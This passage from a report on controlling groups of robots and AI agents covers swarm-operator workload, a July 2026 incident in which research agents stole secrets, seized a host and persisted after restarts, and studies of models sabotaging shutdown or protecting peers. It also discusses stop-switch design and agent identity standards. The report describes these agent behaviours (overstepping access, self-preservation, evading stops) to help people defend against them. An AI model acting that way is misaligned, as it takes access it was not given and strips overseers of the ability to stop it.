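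The formula can also be too pessimistic for coordinated robots, since one command may direct many of them. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that fan-out varies too much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour to set a universal limit. In their experiments, 34 people watched short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and reported the colour of one that vanished. When the swarm shrank by two drones between clips, people often felt busier than if it had been the smaller size all along. When it grew by eight or more, they made more mistakes. The task tested only monitoring, much of which software could do, but the results suggest that a limit measured with a steady number of robots may not hold when robots keep joining and leaving.

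### The OFFSET field exercises

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the last exercise, held in November 2021 at a mock town in Fort Campbell, and conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

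The operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the robots on a model of the town. The team had written mission plans in advance, and the commander launched them in phases. The commander could also order tactics, such as inspecting a building, and let the software choose nearby robots with suitable cameras. On the main days, the team had 81 to 93 physical robots and added 30 to 125 simulated ones, which looked much like the physical robots to the commander.

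A fan-out calculation shows how much this arrangement depended on automation. The drones' batteries lasted at most 20 minutes, so if each of 100 drones had needed the commander's attention once per battery, the commander could have spent only about 12 seconds on each. Instead, a drone with a low battery could call its own replacement and fly home.

Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. It counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload.

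| Period | Overloaded estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 recorded shifts | 377 of 12,181 | 3.1% |
| November 16, while official visitors watched | 70 of 432 | 16.2% |
| November 16, after most had left | 57 of 1,216 | 4.7% |
| November 17, midday shift with high winds and network faults | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |

(Adams and colleagues give the overall share as 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates rather than the total.)

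The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Launching a prepared plan took little effort, while composing a new tactic took much more. Commanders normally let blocked robots sort themselves out, but on the day visitors were watching, the commander began to intervene earlier to get the swarm moving. This added work contributed to several minutes of overload.

In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says the commanders never felt unable to continue. But one commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose robots. The software could launch real drones when the commander wanted only simulated ones, which could have endangered people working in the launch area, so the commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand.

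The study has other limits. It had only two commanders, both of whom had worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using average values from a model of a different task, even though watching the swarm was a large part of the job. Four of the 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots. The phrase "a single human" also leaves out the people who changed batteries, watched for danger and kept the network running. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a system at the same exercise that another team built for one operator and more than 150 vehicles.

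A commander can have a tolerable workload and still lack control of the swarm. On November 17, drones began to fall almost as soon as they launched, probably because of the wind. The commander's display was not receiving their positions, and the first attempts to recall them came about six minutes after launch. The next day, two commanders shared the swarm, and the one whose workload the team measured was never overloaded. But the log did not record which commander issued each order, so nobody could have used it to establish who was responsible for a mistake.

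### What the debate on autonomous weapons adds

Verbruggen's paper, written for a European arms-control consortium and hosted by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes swarms with a central planner from decentralised ones, in which robots vote on a plan or react to their neighbours. Armies like decentralised swarms because they keep working when communications fail and have no single leader for an enemy to destroy. But the same features make them harder to predict and direct. Testing every robot does not show how the group will behave, and some researchers doubt that an operator could always call off a mission that had gone wrong.

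Verbruggen thought in 2019 that operational military swarms were decades away, and two years later the OFFSET exercises had large swarms flying outdoors. But in the system Adams and colleagues studied, a central dispatcher passed on the orders and assigned many of the robots, so that system provides little evidence about the decentralised swarms that worry Verbruggen most.

An operator who picks a tactic from a playbook is choosing among the designers' ideas, which may not fit the situation, so the swarm may carry out the designers' intentions rather than the operator's. Verbruggen cites a comparison of two American air-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot. Aegis commanders write rules for each mission, while Patriot operators choose from preset modes, so Aegis comes closer to capturing the commander's intent. This favours swarm playbooks that the responsible person can adapt before each mission.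 Otherwise, operators may be legally accountable for outcomes they had little power to shape.

If a swarm's own operator cannot tell what it is about to do, an opponent is even less likely to, and may mistake survey drones that stray over a border for an attack. An unarmed swarm can also supply the information that leads to a strike. Verbruggen therefore argues for considering more than the weapons that choose their own targets, which the UN talks have focused on.

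Those talks have not produced binding rules. On November 21, 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. Members instead asked a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it will be binding.

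Stop Killer Robots' headline is *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes those states as supporting one or open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. For a swarm, such rules would have to specify whether a person must control each robot's choice of target or only the whole group's task and area.

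### Does this carry over to language-model agents?

The proofs for robot swarms do not carry over to language-model agents, because they rely on a known equation for how each robot responds to its neighbours. Engineers have no reliable equation of this kind for language-model agents. An agent's response to a message depends on the wording, on everything else in its history and on the version of the model. It may also misread an instruction or decide not to follow it.

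The links between agents are just as uncertain. In the line of robots, one extra link made it impossible to control the followers separately. OpenAI's agents created new links among themselves within a day or so of the company's restart, and when their main coordinators stopped, another coordinator emerged. Someone steering such a group through its orchestrator cannot assume that the other agents will keep following it.

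Some practical lessons, including one about symmetry, hold without the equations. If the purchasing manager sends the same instruction to six identical search agents, they can't tell from it how to divide the suppliers. Their answers will differ by chance, but she won't control how. To divide the work as she wants, she has to give each agent a different input, such as its own region to search.

Delays can also lead the operator to overcorrect. Suppose she tells the orchestrator to halve spending on laptops, sees orders still arriving under the old instructions, and sends the message again. Some agents may then halve the budget twice. "Spend no more than €18,000 in total" is safer because repeating it doesn't change the limit. Waiting for the group to settle makes sense when she is adjusting its work, but not when it is doing serious harm.

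When software plans for a swarm, the operator's work can shift from planning to dealing with failures in the plan. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system in which a language model helps plan a swarm's tasks. Volunteers were under little stress while the plan worked, but more when part of it failed and they had to go back to the model.

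Of the four steering methods, setting boundaries probably carries over best, provided that software outside the agents enforces them. For example, a cap on total spending holds however the agents respond to one another, as long as every payment goes through that software. The effects of leaders, parameters and playbooks all depend on how the agents respond, so an owner has to measure those effects.

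The question about the middle robot suggests how to do that. The manager could run the purchasing team many times on the same simulated month and, in a random half of the runs, tell the orchestrator to buy fewer laptops but the usual number of chairs. If purchases of both fall, she cannot steer them separately through the orchestrator, even though it generally follows her instructions. The runs would also show how long the team takes to settle after a change, and so how long she should wait before correcting it. She would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed or the agents gained a new way to communicate, including any they found themselves.

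## How can a group be stopped and its effects undone?

If people cannot steer a group towards acceptable behaviour, they must be able to stop it. Stopping a group takes five steps: deciding to stop it, finding every member, cutting the agents' powers, confirming that they have stopped, and repairing the effects. OpenAI's published timeline of its response in July 2026 shows how long these steps can take, even for a company that owns all the agents.

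| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the package service |
| July 19, 14:43 to 16:48 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Responders ended six workloads that agents had started, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, blocked new ExploitGym runs and denied outbound traffic from research sandboxes |
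| July 23 | Staff reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, and OpenAI locked down the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family |

### Deciding to stop

A simple rule is to stop when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the cost of stopping. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping, that means stopping when

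*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose a day's pause costs the purchasing company €2,000, and a real fault would cost it €50,000. The manager should then stop the team whenever she thinks the chance of a real fault is above 4%.

Evidence about a group of agents often arrives in pieces, so several people may each see a signal too weak to justify a stop while nobody combines the signals. The person on call may also lack the authority to halt someone else's experiment. OpenAI says it is now clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

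On July 19, it took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to stop the first runs. OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit for ruling out a real problem. That limit might have stopped the agents before they read the stored secrets, but staff can only pause work that they have identified, and OpenAI did not immediately connect the alert to ExploitGym. The company is therefore developing tools to halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task.

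### Finding every member

Responders need more than an inventory of running agents. OpenAI describes the checkpoint it found on July 29 as "low-traffic", which suggests that responders overlooked it because it was doing little. A list of every saved version of the model, running or not, would have been a better starting point.

Owners can estimate how many members they have missed by comparing two lists, as ecologists do when they count animals. Suppose the harness's launch records name 180 agents, the network logs show 150, and 135 appear in both. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is

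180 × 150 / 135 = 200

Together the lists contain 195 agents, so about five are probably missing from both. More may be missing, because an agent missing from one list is often harder to find when compiling the other.

An inventory also has to cover what can outlast an agent's process:

- **Credentials.** On July 9, agents obtained access tokens for the package service that were valid for a year.
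- **Notes and files.** The leftover material that agents reused on July 19 included keys, which gave them administrator rights again.
- **Programs.** Wijk and colleagues describe automated tools that sent information to the message board after the agent that set them up had ended. Agents also left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds.
- **Learned behaviour.** Every copy of the research model has whatever habits it acquired in training, and models derived from it may have them too.

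The last item probably explains why OpenAI extended the shutdown to derived models on July 25. It did not shut down GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part in the attack. That choice is defensible if the safeguards in the public version work, but it means OpenAI relied on containment for one of the two models involved.

### Cutting the agents' powers

Responders can end an agent's loop, revoke its credentials or cut its network connection. Ending the loop stops that agent but not the programs it started elsewhere. Revoking credentials blocks those programs too, if the services they use check credentials at every action. Cutting the network connection works even when responders do not know what is running on a machine, but it also halts legitimate work there.

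Small delays matter when there are many agents. If 1,200 agents each take 100 actions an hour, together they take 2,000 a minute. A service that rechecks credentials only every ten minutes could let through 20,000 actions after the order to stop.

When agents delegate authority, they create more credentials to revoke. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one agent's authority should also invalidate every credential derived from it. Responders would then not have to trace each delegate, but this cannot cover credentials that agents issued to themselves with a stolen key. To cancel those, the owner has to replace the key, which also invalidates every legitimate credential that depends on it.

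Asking agents to stop is much less reliable. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), agents checked a server's health and, after one or two commands, received an order to halt. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of their 40 runs. No agent mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output, and all 20 agents that received it as a message in the conversation acknowledged it but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same task.

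Munirathinam then had the harness end the loop as soon as it detected the order to stop. This worked in all 120 runs across six models, whereas only 28 of 120 agents stopped when the decision was left to them. Because the harness ends the loop without any decision by the model, this result tests the engineering and not the agents' behavior. The method works only on loops that the owner controls.

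### Confirming that the group has stopped

Silence is weak evidence that every agent has stopped. If a surviving agent acts at random, on average once every *x* days, the chance that it does nothing for *T* days is

e^(−*T*/*x*)

The owner has to watch for about 3*x* days to bring that chance down to 5%, which means three days for an agent that acts once a day and three weeks for one that acts once a week. OpenAI found the additional checkpoint six days after staff reported that the model family was shut down.

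Waiting is therefore a poor substitute for a complete inventory, though owners can make surviving agents or programs easier to detect. For example, any attempt to use a cancelled credential shows that some agent or program still has it. OpenAI plans to add similar decoys, which raise an alarm when something touches them. The evidence should come from systems that the agents could not alter. On July 19, agents read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, among other secrets, so responders had reason to distrust even that tool.

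### Repairing the effects

People can undo some effects by restoring a system from a snapshot, which is a copy saved earlier. This fails if the snapshot already contains those effects. Restoring OpenAI's package service from a late June snapshot, for example, would have brought back the first message board. Restoring a snapshot also erases legitimate work done since it was saved. After July 19, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised and began to rebuild the affected cluster, database and storage from scratch.

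When nobody can erase an effect, a compensating action can offset it. The purchasing manager can cancel an order, ask for a refund or send a correction. But as Reid and colleagues point out, no organisation can reverse by itself what it has already committed or sent to another. The company has to rely on the other side's cooperation, the contract or the courts, all of which work much more slowly than agents.

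| Effect on another organisation | Who can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| An order | The supplier, or the buyer within an agreed cancellation period | Fees, and sales the supplier turned down meanwhile |
| A payment | The recipient, or sometimes a bank | Losses while the money was missing |
| An exposed credential | Its owner, by replacing it | Anything that someone did with it first |
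| A false message | The sender can only correct it | Decisions that the recipient already made |
| Disclosed data | Nobody | Unknown copies, and what people learned from them |

Exposing private data is the clearest case of an irreversible effect. In July, agents that had taken private data copied some of it into public repositories. OpenAI arranged for files to be removed from an outside storage account that agents had used, but deleting a public file does not show whether anyone has already downloaded it.

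Before anything goes wrong, companies can make some commitments easier to reverse. Reid and colleagues recommend cancellation periods for high-value deals and requiring a person to approve irreversible ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that the legal document revoking an agent's authority should specify the status of anything the agent attempts afterwards. A supplier would then know whether an order placed after the stop is binding, but only if the supplier and the buyer had agreed to these terms in advance.

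### Could agents learn to avoid a stop?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, may learn that interruptions reduce its reward. Safe interruptibility means that the agent learns neither to avoid nor to provoke interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined it for a single agent in 2016. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to several agents.

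In their example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Both cars earn more reward for driving fast, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. When it snows and Adam wants to slow down, he is now afraid to brake. His brake still works, and Bob never interrupted his own car, so making each car safe on its own would not have prevented the problem.

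In the mathematical version, each agent keeps a table of values, *Q*, for its actions in each situation and updates it after every step. Let *θ* be the probability that an interruption takes effect. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation, and their updates must satisfy

P(*Q*ₜ₊₁ = *q* | *Q*ₜ, *s*, *a*, *θ*) = P(*Q*ₜ₊₁ = *q* | *Q*ₜ, *s*, *a*)

where *s* is the situation and *a* the action. In words, how often people interrupt must not change what an agent learns from taking a given action in a given situation.

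Whether this holds depends on what the agents can observe. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force A to choose 0 and B to choose 1. Left alone, B prefers 1 and chooses 0 only as an occasional experiment, with probability *ε*/2. If A records only its own choices, it finds that choosing 0 pays off with probability

(1 − *θ*) × *ε*/2

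With *ε* = 0.2, that is 10% without interruptions and 1% when *θ* = 0.9. A's estimate of its own action has changed because people interrupted B. If A records both agents' choices, the problem disappears, because two zeros always earn a reward of 1 and a mismatch always earns 0.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents which observe everyone's actions meet the definition if they explore enough and their update rule ignores interruptions. Agents that observe only their own actions can fail to meet it, but they do meet it if they are told whenever any agent is interrupted and discard what happened in that step. In the example, A's estimate then returns to 10%.

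The proof covers agents that do not communicate, store values in tables and fully observe each of a finite number of situations. Language-model agents exchange messages, use neural networks and see only part of their environment, and nobody seems to have extended the theorem to them. Even under its assumptions, the result covers only single learning steps. Interruptions can still make some situations more common, which can push the agents towards one stable pattern of behaviour rather than another.

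Discarding interrupted steps would also be risky for language models. It works in the theorem because an interruption gives no further information about the outcome once the situation and actions are known. In practice, people often stop an agent because they have seen a bad result. If developers removed all such runs from training, they would lose the examples of conduct they most need to correct.

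Later experiments tested whether language models resist being stopped, rather than what they learn from it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, told models partway through a series of questions that continuing would trigger a shutdown. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some did so up to 97% of the time.

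The cause of shutdown resistance is disputed. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that the resistance it studied vanished once the prompt said that complying with shutdown took priority over the task, so conflicting instructions may explain much of it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. These objections weaken the claim that models have a drive to survive, but owners still have reason for concern, because instructions in a working group often conflict and an agent that misunderstands a stop order keeps running.

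Agents in a group may also protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models that knew only of past interactions with another model. All eight sometimes acted to prevent that model's shutdown, for instance by disabling the shutdown process, at rates of up to 99% for cooperative peers. They also protected themselves more when a peer was present. These were constructed tests, but they are a good reason not to rely on an orchestrator to pass a stop order to its delegates.

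### One stop switch or several?

A central switch is quick to use and makes it clear who is responsible. It is also a single point of failure. Agents may overload it or gain control of it, and one mistaken order halts the whole group. Several switches avoid dependence on one component, but the owner then has to decide how many must be triggered to stop the group.

Suppose each switch responds to 90% of real emergencies and wrongly fires on 1% of ordinary days, and that the switches' errors are independent.

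| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | Ordinary days with a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three switches to agree looks best here, but real switches often make the same errors because they rely on the same logs or model. Where delay is dangerous, it makes more sense to let any one switch pause the group and to require several people to approve a restart. An unnecessary pause loses some work, but restarting the group when it should stay stopped can repeat what happened after OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7.

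A distributed design can also stop agents by default. Each harness receives permission to run for a limited time, such as ten minutes, and ends the agent's loop if the permission isn't renewed. Agents cannot escape a stop by disabling the central service, since their permissions then run out. However, an outage in that service also halts the whole group. Reid and colleagues would also cap how many agents can run at once. A time limit works only if delegates inherit the original deadline, because otherwise an agent can launch a replacement just before its own time runs out.

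The switch also has to distinguish real orders from forged ones. Munirathinam's harness stopped when a fixed piece of text appeared in a tool's output. It never stopped by mistake in 60 harmless runs, but nobody tried to trigger it in those runs. Anyone able to put that text where agents would read it could have halted them, so a real order needs a signature that the harness can verify.

Stopping a group suddenly can cause damage. Suppose a purchasing agent has paid a supplier but not yet recorded the payment. If the team later restarts from its records, it may pay again. The owner can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number that the bank accepts only once. For longer sequences, such as cancelling one contract and signing another, designers should put the irreversible step last. When someone orders a stop, the switch can block all new transactions while ordinary software, rather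 than the agents, completes or cancels those already under way.

### What a stop drill should measure

A credible drill starts with a warning sign rather than an order to stop, so that it also tests the decision whether to stop the group. Before the drill, testers plant harmless things that a shutdown could miss, such as an agent that acts once a day, a copy of a model under another name, a scheduled program, and a note with instructions for new agents to resume the work. The table shows what to measure and, where OpenAI's account allows a comparison, what happened in July.

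| Measure | How to measure it | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | From the first warning to the first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes on July 19 |
| Time to full stop | From the first stop to the end of the last member | More than nine days |
| Members missed | Planted survivors still active when staff declare the stop complete | At least one checkpoint |
| Harm after the order | Actions, spending and data that still get out | No total published, but one administrator account lasted another seven hours |
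| Damage from the stop | Unfinished transactions and lost legitimate work | Not published |
| Return after a restart | Old notes, credentials or habits that reappear | A new message board about a day after the July 7 restart |

An average stopping time can hide the few agents that take longest to stop. Suppose 190 of 200 agents stop within a minute of the order and the other ten take three hours. The average is about ten minutes, but if each agent performs 100 actions an hour, those ten account for 3,000 of the roughly 3,300 actions performed after the order.

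Some drills should be held at night or at weekends, without notice, and with the main switch or a key staff member unavailable. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults, such as missing agents and delayed responses, to see whether a system contains them. Testers should also include harmless warnings so they can count wrongful stops.

The agents should not be able to tell a drill from a real stop, because some may behave better when they recognise a test. Developers also need to track which drills end up in training data. If a model earns less reward in runs that a drill cuts short, training could teach it to avoid the stop procedure.

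## Who controls agents that belong to different owners?

A company can rehearse shutting down a group of agents if it has authority over all of them. Once its agents trade with agents owned by suppliers or strangers, each owner can stop only its own agents. Reid and colleagues assign a governance tier according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents, so a single outside agent can change the tier of the whole group.

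### One purchasing agent in three settings

Suppose the purchasing manager asks one agent to buy a server. At first the agent works only with the company's other agents. It checks the stock list, collects requests from departments and prepares an order for the agent that handles payments. The company can read all these agents' records, cut their budgets and switch them off.

The agent then enters an online marketplace to negotiate with suppliers' agents. In an example from Reid and colleagues, the manager authorises $20,000 by mistake, notices the error during several days of negotiation, and lowers the limit to the intended $10,000 in the company's system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The manager cannot undo the deal alone, and her practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

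The marketplace could have prevented this by requiring both agents to confirm the terms with their owners just before committing, or by allowing a cooling-off period. It can also define words that companies use differently. For example, one company may take "deadline" to mean the day the goods leave the warehouse, and another the day they arrive. A standard order form with a deadline field does not remove that difference.

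Neither company can inspect the other's records. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company should cryptographically sign its own, so that investigators can combine them into one account. A signature stops a company from later changing its records without detection, but it does not prove that the records were true.

Some harms are visible only to whoever runs the marketplace. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. A seller that checked its own program would have seen it respond sensibly to competitors' prices, and had little reason to look further because it was profiting.

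Finally, in Reid and colleagues' hypothetical case, the agent goes to the open internet and finds a product-comparison tool in a public directory. The tool skews its comparisons and copies the data that agents send it. No review board can remove it, and the manager has nowhere to complain. Another agent may have written the tool. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of such tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

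| Ability | Inside the company | In the marketplace | On the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | The company can read every agent's records | The company sees its own agent, and the operator also sees trades between agents | The company sees its own agent and the replies it gets |
| Limit | The company sets every limit | The company limits its own agent, and the operator limits what passes between agents | The company limits only its own agent |
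| Stop | The company can stop every agent | The company can stop its own agent, and the operator can suspend any participant | The company can withdraw its own agent, and nobody can stop all the others |
| Answer for | The company | The companies, under agreed rules for disputes | Anyone whom a court can identify and reach |

On the open internet, a company can limit its agent's powers so that a hostile partner could do little with them. This suits an agent that answers customers' questions, but not one that has to find and pay new suppliers. The alternative is to give the agent wider powers and rely on standards that other owners have adopted voluntarily.

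### What machinery could the owners share?

A supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent needs to know which company is behind it. Mature technical standards exist for digital credentials that could prove this, but no widely trusted organisation issues such credentials to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Nobody yet has the standing or the funding to do the same for agents.

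Cancelling a credential is also difficult because the issuer does not know everyone who might check it. Issuers can instead make credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts a day, someone who steals it at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average. A ten-minute lifetime cuts that to five minutes, but an agent that runs for 30 days then needs 4,320 credentials and stops working if the issuer is unavailable.

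Payment companies have made more progress. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. The system probably works because a bank has already identified the cardholder and one company's rules bind everyone involved. Agent Pay is therefore an example of federated governance and does not show how strangers could identify one another's agents without a common authority.

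Reputation systems also depend on knowing who owns each agent. Otherwise, an owner can register a hundred agents and have 99 of them praise the other one, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. A system could count one vote per owner, but only if a reliable register linked each agent to its owner. Reid and colleagues add that language models give praise too much weight when they combine reports about an agent, so a reputation system also has to reward negative reports.

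Common message formats already exist. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents communicate with each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that such protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

| Machinery | What works now | What is under way | What is still only a proposal |
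|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Identity systems within companies and payment networks | Technical standards and guidance | A trusted issuer for agents on the open internet |
| Link to a responsible party | Ownership records within some companies and platforms | Work to connect agents to existing company identities | A public register that ties each agent to a legal person |
| Message formats | MCP and A2A | Efforts to make vendors' agents work together | Agreed meanings for terms across industries |
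| Reputation | No system that resists both fake identities and biased praise | Early registries, such as MIT's Project NANDA | Scores that hold across platforms |
| Population-level monitoring | An operator can monitor its own platform | Early research on combining partial views | Monitoring across the open internet |
| Emergency stops | Halts on a single platform or stock exchange | No standards body has brought the operators together | A halt across platforms |

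The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on agents in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* says its approach is to foster industry-led standards and open protocols. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST has also produced a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. More recent NIST blog posts include *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), which argues that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). These steps are preparatory and do not require anyone to identify an agent.

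Other bodies are working on parts of the same problem. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, describes efforts by GLEIF, which oversees identity codes for companies, and FIDO, an alliance that develops login standards, to verify agents and record human approval. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announces a new name for an agent identity framework donated to the foundation, and iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable* reports on a new industry consortium. This parallel work may produce competing standards, and Reid and colleagues warn that vendors can also implement the same standard differently. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), official Doug Cossa said that even US government agencies lack a unified system for identifying agents.

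*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that NIST's safety playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. Identity standards have a similar weakness. They help a company recognise agents whose owners want them recognised, but would have done little for Hugging Face, where the attacking agents used real customers' credentials.

### Sandbox economies

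Tomašev and colleagues propose putting many of these mechanisms into a controlled market where agents buy and sell services. They developed the idea partly because general capability might first emerge from a network of agents, but the market could also govern ordinary trade. A closed market, where agents deal only with one another and cannot affect the outside world, is safer but less realistic and less useful. A partly open market has defined channels to the outside, and software or people check what passes through each one.

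To enter, the purchasing agent would need a cryptographic identity that a central directory links to its verified owner. Any agent it created would inherit that link. The purchasing agent would also register a role, such as buyer, that would determine which data and tools it can use. It would need certificates showing that it resists manipulation and that authorised overseers can interrupt it. For high-stakes work, its owner would have to deposit money and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

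The deposit has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose cheating earns *G* if nobody notices, and the market detects it with probability *p*, in which case the owner loses the deposit *S* and gains nothing. Cheating then has a negative expected return if

*S* > *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

To deter cheating that would gain €10,000, the deposit must exceed €10,000 if the market catches half of all cheating, €40,000 if it catches 20%, and €190,000 if it catches 5%. A market with poor detection would therefore need deposits that only large companies could afford.

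If the number of trades in the market jumps or one group of agents takes over too much computing power, the market's software first raises transaction costs or slows particular agents. In a severe case, it pauses all non-essential activity until someone has analysed the problem. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact trigger levels secret, because agents could otherwise stay just below them.

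For audits, the market records transactions and decisions in a ledger that participants can add to but not alter. Each entry contains a code computed from the one before, so if someone changed an old entry, it would no longer match the code in the next one. Several independent bodies would have the authority to investigate and intervene.

The hardest part to design is the connection to the outside world. The purchasing agent is useful only if its order leads to a real server and a real payment, but any channel that allows these effects could also allow harmful ones. Tomašev and colleagues want people to check these outputs, but acknowledge that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. They also say that many of their proposed measures still need developing, so there is no working market of this kind to test.

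### Would agents stay outside?

Safety checks cost money and take time, so owners who skip them can undercut those who do not. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents behaved deceptively during crises, and these agents accumulated wealth 234% faster than honest ones.

Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents can charge a higher price. Buyers have a reason to pay it if an unsafe agent's failure would harm them. But if the harm falls on strangers, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face, a buyer saves money by choosing an uncertified agent.

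The market's members can also refuse to deal with outsiders, but this works only once the market is large enough. Suppose a supplier could earn €100,000 a year from sales to agents, and joining the market costs €20,000. If member buyers refuse outside suppliers but member suppliers may still sell to anyone, joining pays once members account for more than 20% of purchases. If member suppliers must refuse outside buyers too, joining means giving up the rest of the trade. It then pays only if

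100,000 × *s* − 20,000 > 100,000 × (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the members' share of purchases. That requires a share above 60%. Strict separation protects a market's members better, but it also makes the market harder to start. A government or a very large retailer could get it past the threshold by requiring its own suppliers to join.

Even a large market would not stop agents that gain more by operating outside it. An owner committing fraud, for example, does not want its agents to carry an identity that can be traced to its company. International agreement could reduce the number of places where such owners can operate, and Tomašev and colleagues call for harmonised standards to prevent safe havens. Until countries agree on such standards, a market can control which agents enter it but cannot protect people whom outside agents harm elsewhere.

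### Who controls the operator?

The operator of such a market could set the entry rules, see every trade and suspend any participant. Because the triggers for halting agents would be secret, abuse would be difficult to prove. A supplier whose agents were halted could not tell whether they had set off a trigger or the operator had favoured a competitor.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. They say whoever governs the infrastructure must remain accountable, but do not explain in detail how. Ruan proposes separating the powers to write rules, carry out tasks and judge results, so that no agent or group of agents holds all three. This addresses the risk of capture, but the design relies on a blockchain and digital token from the NetX Foundation, with which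 Ruan is affiliated. Anyone who gained control of that infrastructure might be able to take all three powers.

As a simpler safeguard, an independent body could keep a copy of the ledger and the secret triggers, and hear appeals from agents' owners. Competition among several markets would also limit each operator's power. But agents would then trade across markets, and a brake in one market would not stop agents in another.

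### What the law requires of human overseers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system and must make oversight possible. The deployer uses the system and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act counts certain uses as high-risk, including hiring and assessing people's credit, so these duties would not normally apply to an agent that buys servers.

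These duties work best when one provider supplies one system to one deployer. They can miss outcomes that arise across firms, as in Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, where many applicants got no interview at any firm. Under the Act, every firm would have to oversee its own system, and every overseer might correctly conclude that the system was working as intended, but none of the firms would have to oversee the combined result.

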